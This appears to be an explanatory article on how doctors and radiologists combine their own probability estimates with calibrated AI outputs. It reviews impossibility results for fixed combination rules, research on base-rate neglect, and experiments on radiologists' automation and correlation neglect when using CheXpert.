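A fixed rule can turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, for example by averaging them and answering yes above 50%, or by following whichever party is more confident. Such a rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the situation. This is a low standard, since one would hope to do better than the most accurate party. Yet the only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

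Their method of proof can produce a clinic with the familiar numbers. It has 1,478 patients, and the percentages are probabilities of pneumonia.

| Patients | Have pneumonia? | Doctor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | No | 30% | 87% |
| 39 | Yes | 30% | 100% |
| 609 | Yes | 100% | 87% |
| 91 | No | 87% | 30% |
| 39 | Yes | 100% | 30% |
| 609 | Yes | 87% | 100% |

Both the doctor and the AI are calibrated. The doctor gives 130 patients a 30 percent chance of being sick, and 39 of them are. She gives 700 patients an 87 percent chance, and 609 of them are sick. Everyone to whom she gives 100 percent is sick. The AI's estimates have the same totals. If either decided alone, calling patients sick when their estimated chance was above 50 percent, they would miss 39 sick patients and wrongly call 91 healthy patients sick, making 130 errors in total.

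Now suppose they average their percentages. Every patient with a 30 and an 87 gets an average of 58.5, which counts as a yes, but all 182 of these patients are healthy. Together they are wrong about 182 patients, whereas either of them alone would have been wrong about 130. Following the more confident side leads to the same 182 errors, because 87 is further from 50 than 30 is. Multiplying the odds as if the evidence were independent and the base rate were 50 percent also leads to these errors, because the result is 74 percent, which is still a yes.

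Ruling out pneumonia whenever the doctor gives 30 percent and the AI gives 87 would work well in this clinic, but it would fail in a second clinic where all 261 patients with those percentages are sick. The second clinic also has 609 healthy patients who get 30 percent from the doctor and 0 from the AI, and 39 healthy patients who get 0 from the doctor and 87 from the AI. The doctor and the AI are again both calibrated. For a patient with a 30 and an 87, the true chance of pneumonia is therefore zero in the first clinic and 100 percent in the second, and the two percentages alone can't be used to tell which clinic the patient is in.

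This happens because calibration describes the average over all the patients to whom the AI gives 87 percent. Among those to whom this doctor also gives 30 percent, any share could be sick. Certainty is the exception, because if every patient to whom the AI gives 100 percent is sick, so is every patient in any smaller group of them. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest a safe arrangement in which one side makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. An estimate of 95 percent is not certain enough for this, though, and a system that is occasionally wrong when it gives 100 percent is not calibrated.

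The general proof works in the same way. If a rule doesn't always follow the doctor, it goes against her at some pair of percentages, and one can invent a clinic in which doing so is a mistake and the rule does no better than the AI. If the rule doesn't always follow the AI either, one can invent a second clinic with the roles reversed. Across the two clinics combined, the rule does worse than both the doctor and the AI.

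These clinics are contrived. The theorem shows that any sensible rule can fail, but not how often one will fail in a real clinic. It also applies only to the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions. Under squared error, as Peng and colleagues note, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate one. Averaging is therefore defensible for someone who has to report a probability and knows nothing about the overlap, though it is rarely the best choice.

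### What else one would have to know

According to Peng and colleagues, successful methods for combining predictions use one of two things that their own set-up lacks. Some rely on independence, as when a majority of jurors who judge separately does better than a single juror. Others learn from records of each party's predictions and the actual outcomes. Nobody can ensure that a doctor and an AI are independent, so the remaining option is to keep records. In the clinic with 1,478 patients, anyone who had recorded each pair of estimates and the outcome would soon have noticed that patients with estimates of 30% and 87% were always healthy.

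Such records are hard to get when a model is new or the truth takes years to emerge. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who knows how her estimates relate to the AI's, but not exactly how the AI's relate to the truth. They show that she can be sure to gain from using the AI's estimates if they are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. To do so, she gives a small weight to the part of the AI's estimate that her own doesn't predict. If their errors tend to go the same way, a guaranteed gain requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person.

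They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. After the researchers corrected the human forecasts for their own systematic errors, adding the AI's forecasts brought no further improvement. When humans and the AI predicted the results of 43 social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and adding the AI's forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 percent. Instructing the model to take a contrarian view made the correlation negative for these experiments and increased the reduction to about 6 percent, but with the same instruction the correlation on ForecastBench was still 0.50.

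Improving the AI may also undermine the assumption of independence. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study a common method that multiplies an AI's probabilities by a person's track record, meaning how often they give each answer when a given answer is true. The method assumes that, once the truth is known, the AI's output doesn't help predict the person's answer. But a very good AI picks up the same features that people respond to, so its output does help. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined percentages become less well calibrated as the AI approaches the best possible predictor.

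They also describe a solution from earlier work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, which is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. Among patients given a 30 percent chance of pneumonia by this doctor and an 87 percent chance by the AI, 87 in 100 would then have it. She could adopt the AI's number without knowing the base rates or overlap, but somebody would first have to record her estimates for many patients and find out which of them had pneumonia.

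## Do people allow for how common a condition is?

The doctor needs a base rate to combine an AI's output with her own estimate. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people use a base rate they know. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another 86 people were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful 45-year-old who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

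The average answer was 50 percent in the group told there were 30 engineers and 55 percent in the group told there were 70. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds that a sketch described an engineer should have been 5.4 times the first group's. If the first group gave a sketch 50 percent, the second should have given it 84 percent.

People could use the base rate when they had no other information. When they were asked about a man without a sketch, the two groups correctly answered 30 and 70 percent. But when they read about Dick, whose sketch contained nothing relevant to his job, the median answer in both groups was 50 percent. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people judged how closely each man resembled a typical engineer, which doesn't depend on how many engineers there are. Giving the base rate too little weight became known as base-rate neglect.

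### The mammogram problem

*Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) gives the best-known medical example. In it, 1 percent of women at screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 percent of the women with cancer (its hit rate) and for 9.6 percent of the women without it (its false alarm rate). If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

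In Eddy's problem, a woman who tests positive has about a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, because women without cancer so outnumber those with it that most positive results are false alarms. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) reports that about 95 out of 100 physicians told Eddy the chance was between 70 and 80 percent.

These physicians may have made a worse error than ignoring the base rate. Someone who treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the test, but otherwise calculates correctly, gets 80 / (80 + 9.6), or 89 percent. An answer near 80 looks more like the inverse fallacy, which is mistaking the chance of a positive result given disease for the chance of disease given a positive result. These chances can be very different, just as most professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people are professional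 basketball players.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked 60 students in Salzburg to write down their working on 15 problems of this kind. When all the information was in percentages, 16 percent of the solutions were correct. In 23 percent, the student gave the hit rate or adjusted it by a few points, which is the inverse fallacy. In another 7 percent, the student subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 70 percent for the mammogram. Some students multiplied the base rate by the hit rate but forgot the false alarms, which gives 0.8 percent for the mammogram, far too low.

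### Not knowing the base rate

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave staff at Harvard Medical School a simpler problem, and many got it wrong. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave a version of it to 553 American primary-care practitioners, most of them doctors, in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). In this version, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but is also positive for 5 percent of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would produce one true positive and about 50 false ones. A positive result therefore means a 2 percent chance of disease, but the practitioners' median answer was 95 percent.

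Morgan and colleagues also described realistic patients without giving base rates. For a 45-year-old woman with no special risk and a positive mammogram, the practitioners' median estimate of the chance of cancer was 50 percent, when the evidence supports 3 to 9 percent. They had also put her chance of cancer before the test at 5 percent, about twenty times too high, so the high estimate isn't necessarily base-rate neglect. A mammogram's actual likelihood ratio of 13 to 33 would raise a 5 percent chance to between 41 and 63 percent, so a practitioner who went from 5 to 50 had updated about correctly from the wrong starting point. But many did update too much, since the median likelihood ratio implied by their two estimates was 44.

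Doctors also overestimated the probability of pneumonia. For a 35-year-old smoker with a cough, a fever and reduced breath sounds, their median estimate before the X-ray was 80 percent, while the evidence supported 25 to 42 percent. The doctor with a prior of 30 percent would have been unusually well informed. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios. Telling doctors the base rate would give them a correct starting point, but it would help only if they used it.

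### Radiologists and a hypothetical cancer detector

In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) recruited 28 practising radiologists at two annual radiology conferences in Chicago and showed each of them 20 descriptions of a hypothetical program for detecting breast cancer. CAD (computer-aided detection) software looks for signs of disease in medical images. Each description gave the base rate (how common the cancer was), the program's hit rate and false alarm rate, and its yes-or-no verdict on one mammogram. The radiologists did not see the mammogram. They moved a slider to show how likely the woman was to have cancer.

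In one condition, the base rate was 0.5 percent, the hit rate was 95 percent, the false alarm rate was 5 percent, and the verdict was positive. Of 20,000 women at that base rate, 100 have cancer, and 95 of them get a positive verdict. Another 995 positive verdicts go to the 19,900 women without cancer. So 95 of the 1,090 women with a positive verdict, or 8.7 percent, have cancer.

Ignoring the base rate and committing the inverse fallacy both give 95 percent here, so the researchers couldn't tell from this question alone which mistake a radiologist had made. They therefore varied the numbers, with false alarm rates as high as 95 percent. At a false alarm rate of 50 percent, the correct answer falls to 0.9 percent. Ignoring the base rate would give 66 percent, while the inverse fallacy would still give 95 percent.

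On average, the radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high, but they ranged from 42 points too low to 100 points too high. The estimates were too high on average partly because of the study's design. Across the 40 conditions, the correct answer averages about 5 percent and is never above 51, so a radiologist who answered 50 every time would have been about 45 points too high on average. Other research often has the same problem. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that demonstrations of base-rate neglect usually involve low base rates, and that Koehler disputed in 1996 that the neglect is universal.

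The radiologists seemed to neglect the base rate. Raising it from 0.5 to 5 percent had no significant effect on their estimates, although in the condition above it should have raised the correct answer from 8.7 to 50 percent. But they also made errors that base-rate neglect can't explain. A program with a hit rate of 100 percent never misses a cancer, so when it reports no cancer, the chance of cancer is zero whatever the base rate. The radiologists' estimates in that case were above zero.

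The inverse fallacy doesn't fully explain the errors either. If the radiologists had simply given the hit rate as their answer, their estimates wouldn't have changed with the false alarm rate, but after a positive verdict they did. Branch and colleagues reached the same conclusions about both explanations by comparing statistical models.

They also found that the radiologists ignored the false alarm rate after a negative verdict, and they count this among the sources of error. Ignoring it can't have mattered much, because the correct probability of cancer after a negative verdict was never above 5 percent. The radiologists' bigger mistake was to think that cancer was still fairly likely.

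Each radiologist had only a few minutes for the task, and only three of the 28 specialised in mammography. In a clinic they would also have had the image, and nobody would have asked them for a probability. The experiment shows how radiologists handle the numbers when they have no other information.

### From estimates to decisions

A radiologist has to decide whether to call a patient back for more tests. Branch and colleagues studied this decision with 25 lay people, mostly in their early twenties, who estimated the chance of cancer in some blocks of trials and decided whether to recall the patient in others. The lay people's estimates were 37 points too high on average, somewhat worse than the radiologists', although the base rate had a significant effect on the lay people's estimates.

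These participants recalled 83 percent of patients after a positive verdict and 38 percent after a negative one. A high recall rate can be reasonable, because a woman with an 8.7 percent chance of cancer probably should have more tests. But the participants also recalled many patients whose chance of cancer was zero, which caution can't justify. Their probability estimates accounted for about half of the variation in their recall decisions, so the overestimates probably led to some of the unnecessary recalls.

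Branch and Hegdé then tested whether the errors were specific to cancer. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* (2023), they gave 23 lay people the same kind of problem about mammograms, breathalyser tests of drivers, and a military drone that looks for snipers. Estimates were 33 points too high on average in all three settings. They were 19 points too high in a fourth experiment, which used the drone again with different hit and false alarm rates.

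The verdict accounted for 32 to 53 percent of the variation that Branch and Hegdé's models could explain, and the base rate for 2 percent or less. They nevertheless conclude that no single cause, including base-rate neglect, is enough to explain the errors. They counted a factor as neglected if it contributed significantly less than an equal share, which is an odd standard because Bayes' rule doesn't give the factors equal shares. A better argument for their conclusion is that all the factors together explained only 30 to 45 percent of the variation in people's answers. Much of the rest may be inconsistency, or differences between people.

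### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

With percentages, the calculation for Eddy's mammogram problem is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078.

It is much easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 have a positive mammogram too. The calculation is then

8 / (8 + 95) = 0.078.

Counts like these, all taken from one group of people, are called natural frequencies. They already reflect the base rate, because there are few true positives when few women have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people reason better with counts because humans learnt from experience long before anyone invented percentages. They imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. To judge what a symptom means, she needs to remember only how many people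 with the symptom had the disease and how many did not.

In their experiment, natural frequencies raised the share of correct solutions from 16 to 46 percent and lowered the share with the inverse fallacy from 23 to 12 percent. Doctors also did better with frequencies. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier work by the same two researchers, in which clinicians got only 10 percent of such problems right with percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46 percent of physicians' answers were correct with frequencies.

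Later results are less impressive. McDowell and Jacobs's (2016) meta-analysis of twenty years of research, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, found a pooled success rate of 24 percent with natural frequencies and 4 percent with probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, about three-quarters of people got the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked for the reason and found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again.

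Branch's radiologists also saw frequencies and still made large errors. The screen showed "5 in 1000" next to the base rate of 0.005, for instance. But converting each rate separately doesn't produce natural frequencies in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's sense. If a hit rate of 95 percent becomes "950 in 1000", those 1,000 are all women with cancer, whereas the 1,000 in the base rate are women in general. The radiologist would still have to work out how many of the 5 women with cancer and how many of the other 995 get a positive verdict. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that separate frequencies like these would help no more than percentages do, so the radiologists' errors are weak evidence against the claim that natural frequencies help.

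### Using the base rate twice

Branch and colleagues suggest that programs could show the expected probability of cancer for each mammogram. In the condition with a base rate of 0.5 percent, the screen would show 8.7 percent next to a positive verdict, so the radiologist wouldn't need to calculate it. But a radiologist who has learnt to watch for base-rate neglect might correct for the base rate again, even though the 8.7 percent already accounts for it. If she started from 0.5 percent and treated the 8.7 percent as new evidence, she would estimate the chance of cancer at about 1 in 2,100, when it is really about 1 in 11.

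The doctor with the pneumonia patient could make either mistake. Suppose she hasn't yet examined the patient and knows only that 10 percent of coughing patients in her clinic have pneumonia. What she should do depends on what the AI's output already includes.

| What the AI reports | Base rate already included | Correct probability | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive", with a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 13% | None | 43% | 87%, from ignoring the base rate |
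| "87%", calibrated where half the patients had pneumonia | 50% | 43% | 87%, from ignoring the clinic's base rate |
| "87%", calibrated for her clinic | 10% | 87% | 43%, from using the base rate twice |

The advice "remember the base rate" helps with the first two outputs but does harm with the third. If a doctor follows it when the AI is calibrated for her clinic, she will put the chance of pneumonia below 50% in a group of patients where 87% have it. A percentage calibrated for her clinic looks the same on the screen as one calibrated on other patients, so she can't know whether to adjust it unless somebody tells her which patients the AI was calibrated on. To add evidence from her own examination, she must first convert the percentage into a likelihood ratio.

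An AI that learnt from the wrong mix of patients can also make base-rate neglect worse. In the online study *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice. One version of the AI had learnt from balanced data, the other from data with too many dengue cases. They found that the AI's bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A plausible reason is that a person who forgets that dengue is rare has little reason to object when the AI keeps suggesting it.

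All of these experiments with AI or CAD systems used verdicts or suggested diagnoses, where the danger is ignoring the base rate. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people count the base rate twice when a percentage already includes it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants gave a probability before and after an AI recommendation of "over 21" or "under 21", which is also a verdict. A direct test could show two groups the same calibrated percentage, tell only one group the base rate, and explain to both that the percentage already includes it. If people count the base rate twice, the group that knows it would give lower estimates for a rare condition.

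## How do radiologists combine an AI's probability with their own reading?

Branch and colleagues gave radiologists only numbers. Agarwal and colleagues also showed their radiologists the X-ray, so each had her own reading to combine with the AI's probability. They first circulated the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

### The set-up

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. The probabilities came from CheXpert, a program that Stanford researchers published in 2019. The clinical history included the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. CheXpert uses only the image, and the instructions made this clear.

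For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely she thought it was to be present, then said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung, which pneumonia can cause) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the middle of the chest).

Ideally, one would compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI, but she might remember the patient. The researchers therefore used three designs.

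| Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each condition, none seen twice |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

The first design rules out effects of memory but, unlike the other two, can't show how a radiologist changes her mind about a particular patient. The 33 radiologists in the second design worked for a Vietnamese hospital group, and the rest were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

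Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the judgement of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. The specialists read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50 percent.

The participants prepared by studying 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and they had to pass a comprehension test. About 60 percent had used AI tools in radiology before. In a survey afterwards, only 16 percent thought the AI was inaccurate. Their readings were about as accurate as those of the Stanford radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients, so they were probably making a normal effort.

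### A better reader that doesn't help on average

The AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at distinguishing patients with a finding from those without it. Its AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own had an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists could have benefited from the AI.

Seeing the AI's probability moved radiologists' estimates closer to it. Without the AI, their estimates were about 21 percentage points away from its probability on average, and seeing the probability reduced this gap by 18.3 percent, or about 4 points. But the AI had no detectable effect on the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' standard, which was about 23 points with the X-ray alone. The clinical history reduced that distance by 4 percent, or about 1 point. Radiologists also took about 4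 percent longer per patient with the AI.

Radiologists moved towards the AI's more accurate estimates without becoming more accurate overall, because the AI helped with some patients and did harm with others. When the AI gave a probability below 20 percent, radiologists who saw it made more accurate estimates than those who didn't. When the probability was in the middle of the range, those who saw it made less accurate estimates and more wrong decisions. Few patients had a very high probability, so the effect there is unclear. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the readings of those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

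Using the AI's number correctly could not have made the radiologists worse off on average, so the harm in the middle of the range shows that they combined the evidence incorrectly.

How the AI compares with radiologists depends on whose estimates count as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' average with that of the other participants, the AI was better than only 43 to 48 percent of radiologists. That standard favours the radiologists, since any mistake that most of them make counts as correct. The specialists' standard is also uncertain, because in about 30 percent of cases their average was too close to 50 percent, given how much they disagreed, to be a clear yes or no. The lack of an average benefit from the AI is more secure than the 78 percent figure, because radiologists judged by the other participants' estimates did slightly worse with the AI than without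 it.

### Two weights

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980 to study departures from Bayes' rule:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before seeing the AI).

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weight b is how heavily the radiologist weighs this evidence, and d is how heavily she weighs her own. If both weights are 1 and she has measured the AI's evidence correctly, the equation is Bayes' rule. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

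The researchers estimated that the radiologists counted their own evidence at nearly its full strength (d = 0.88) but the AI's at about a quarter (b = 0.26). Few of them had called the AI inaccurate, so a low opinion of it is unlikely to fully explain why they discounted its evidence.

The doctor with a prior of 30 percent and an AI at 87 percent can serve as an example. If the base rate behind the AI's number is 50 percent, the AI's evidence is simply its log odds, 1.90. With the estimated weights, the calculation is

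0.26 × 1.90 + 0.88 × (−0.85) = 0.49 − 0.75 = −0.25,

which is a probability of about 44 percent. If her evidence and the AI's were independent, the correct answer would be 74 percent. A typical radiologist in her position would therefore still think pneumonia less likely than not, when the evidence makes it about three times as likely as not.

With a base rate of 10 percent, the AI's evidence would be much stronger, at 4.10. She would go to 58 percent instead of 96.

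### Why too little weight can't do harm by itself

Automation neglect wastes some of the AI's evidence, but it can't explain why the AI made some estimates worse. Suppose the doctor measures the AI's evidence correctly and gives her own full weight (d = 1), but gives the AI's a weight of only 0.26. Her estimate then moves in the right direction but not far enough, from 30 percent to 41 percent instead of 74 percent.

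Now suppose she treats anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 50 percent. Without the AI, she wouldn't treat this patient, and at 41 percent she still doesn't. She misses the benefit of the AI's evidence, but is no worse off than if she hadn't seen it. If she had started from 45 percent, she would have moved to 57 percent and treated the patient, which is the right decision because the correct estimate in that case is 85 percent.

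Her new estimate always lies between her old one and the correct one, so it can cross the 50 percent line only if the correct estimate is on the other side. Whenever the AI changes her decision, the evidence therefore supports the new decision better than the old one, although an individual patient may still turn out to be healthy. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any treatment threshold.

Giving the AI too much weight is more dangerous than giving it too little, because the radiologist can overshoot the correct estimate. If her own estimate is 30 percent and the AI's is 60 percent, the correct combined estimate is 39 percent. If she gave the AI three times the proper weight, she would reach 59 percent and treat a patient she should have left alone.

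The proof requires d to be exactly 1, but the estimate was 0.88. A weight below 1 pulls her estimate slightly towards 50 percent whatever the AI displays. Even an output that carried no evidence would move her from 30 percent to 32, which could occasionally cause a wrong decision. But this effect is small, and the researchers estimated d at 1.02 when they fitted a version of the equation in which radiologists allow for the overlap. That version predicted that the AI would help across its whole range.

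### How ignoring the overlap can reverse the evidence

The radiologist and the AI assess the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps. A radiologist who neglects this correlation can give the AI's evidence too much weight, or even revise her estimate in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have pneumonia, a base rate of 10 percent. The AI gives 100 patients a 30 percent probability of pneumonia, and 30 of them have it. For someone who knows nothing else about a patient, an AI probability of 30 percent is evidence for pneumonia because it is well above the base rate. Its likelihood ratio is about 3.9.

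The doctor gives each patient in another group of 100 a 60 percent probability of being sick, and 60 of them are. Since the AI uses the same shadows in their X-rays, it gives most of them a high probability too. It gives 30 percent to only 28 of them, of whom 12 are sick and 16 are healthy, so 43 percent of these 28 patients are sick. An AI reading of 30 percent is surprisingly low for a patient the doctor has put at 60 percent, and she should lower her estimate to 43 percent.

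If she ignores the overlap, she compares the AI's 30 percent with the base rate instead of with the probability the AI usually gives for patients like this one. She then takes it as evidence for pneumonia and raises her own estimate. She would reach 85 percent if she gave the AI's number full weight, and she reaches 67 percent with the estimated weights. If the treatment is risky and she gives it only above 65 percent, she would have been right to withhold it before she saw the AI's number, but now she gives it. Her automation neglect makes the error in her estimate smaller, but not small enough to prevent the wrong decision.

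Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. The specialists judged that the two broad findings were present in about 15 percent of cases, so an AI probability between 20 and 60 percent was above the base rate. Radiologists who saw such a probability gave higher estimates on average than those who didn't, although the researchers calculated that seeing it should have lowered their estimates.

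### Testing the explanation

Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the equation. In the first, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. In the second, they allow for the overlap between the two on the finding being assessed. In the third, they also correctly use what they and the AI think about the patient's other findings. The first version fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.3 compared with 32.2 and 29.3 for the others, and statistical tests rejected the other two. In all three versions, b was well below d.

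The researchers then divided the readings into three groups, according to how a radiologist who ignores the overlap would change their estimate compared with one who updates correctly. The table shows how much the AI changed the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' standard, in percentage points. A minus sign means the estimates got better. Both predictions include automation neglect.

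| Move by someone who ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change | Predicted if radiologists ignore the overlap | Predicted if they allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −1.8 | −14.3 |
| In the right direction, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | +2.3 | −6.0 |

The three observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.2 points, which is why the average effect looked like zero. The version with correlation neglect gets the directions of the changes right, and it is the only version that predicts harm in the bottom row. But the changes it predicts are far too small overall, and the rival version comes closer to the observed change in the top row.

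Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear being sued. They may be reluctant to rule a finding out, and so report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. That would explain why they raised their probabilities when the AI was unsure, but not why they lowered them, and became more accurate, when the AI gave a very low probability.

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not how they would estimate the equation or test its versions against each other, so they could have chosen those methods after seeing the data. The weights also come only from the second and third designs, which had 68 radiologists, nearly half of them from the Vietnamese hospital group. Nobody can observe a correct update directly, so the researchers trained a program to estimate it from the AI's probabilities, the radiologists' unaided ones and the specialists' standard. This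 works only if a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything in the X-ray that she and the AI have both noticed. The finding that uncertain AI outputs do harm doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from comparing readings with and without the AI.

The estimate of automation neglect is less robust than that of correlation neglect. A radiologist who puts the slider at 30 percent may not mean that 30 in 100 such patients have the finding. Participants' estimates averaged 23 percent, but by the specialists' standard the two findings occur only about 15 percent of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues first corrected the unaided estimates to match the actual frequencies, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best, though all three fitted worse than before. But because the two weights are now nearly equal, automation neglect almost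 disappears, and the radiologists seem to underweight all the evidence, including their own. If the doctor's 30 percent were a corrected estimate, she would end at about 65 percent instead of 44.

### Dividing the work

If radiologists misuse the AI's probability, a hospital may do better by not showing it to them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's probability: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They put the cost of a radiologist at $10 per patient and estimated from the participants' recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

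For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51 percent, most of them without seeing the AI's probability. The most accurate division of the work would lead to fewer costly errors than having a radiologist read everything, and would save about $4.90 per patient.

Having radiologists decide cases with the AI's help is rarely the best arrangement. When the AI gives a very low probability, seeing it makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI is unsure, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and they do better without seeing its probability. The AI alone might therefore decide a case it rates at 3 percent, while a radiologist would decide one it rates at 40 percent without seeing that number. But if radiologists combined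 the evidence correctly, and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the best arrangement would be for the AI to decide 21 percent of cases and radiologists with its help to decide the rest.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used data from the 159 radiologists in the first design to train a rule for choosing among the same three options. How often the rule involved a radiologist depended heavily on the penalty for using their time. With no penalty, it involved a radiologist in 94 percent of airspace-opacity cases. With a penalty of 0.05, on a scale where a perfect estimate scores 1, that fell to 8 percent, and with a penalty of 0.1 it fell to zero.

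This experiment alone doesn't justify dividing cases between AI and radiologists in hospitals. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but radiologists look for many in the same image. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they get only the difficult ones. CheXpert is also old, and a better AI would be unsure less often and could safely decide more cases, though it wouldn't necessarily change how radiologists weigh its evidence.

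Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, has since argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI in general. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, he and Eric Topol of Scripps Research said that, on current evidence, neither full integration nor complete automation was the best arrangement.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, later tested this kind of division with new participants in a fact-checking experiment. People online judged whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers registered the experiment in advance and used a first round to predict how well several arrangements would work in a second. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and left the other statements to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those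 other statements made almost no difference and did no measurable harm, whereas the radiologists had done worse when they saw uncertain outputs.

Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers relied too little on the AI's evidence relative to their own, but for a different reason. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b was too low), while the fact-checkers gave it about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgement (d was too high). Better information about the AI's accuracy might help in the radiologists' case, but people who are overconfident like the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

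The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but it would hardly be more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Which radiologists gain

The weights are averages, and people differ widely. In the radiology experiment, 48 percent of participants became more accurate with the AI on the two broad findings. If a hospital could identify in advance who would benefit, it could give the AI's output only to them.

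Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They used data from 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings. On an error scale from 0 to 100, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. These differences are substantial because the radiologists' average errors without the AI ranged only from about 6 to 14. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain.

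Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between radiologists' skill and how much they improved with AI help when they measured skill on some patients and improvement on others. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, a strong but false relationship appeared, in which weaker radiologists seemed to gain most. A radiologist who misjudges a patient by bad luck will probably do better on a second reading of the same patient, with or without help. If researchers use the first reading to measure both her skill and her improvement, she looks like a weak radiologist whom the AI has helped.

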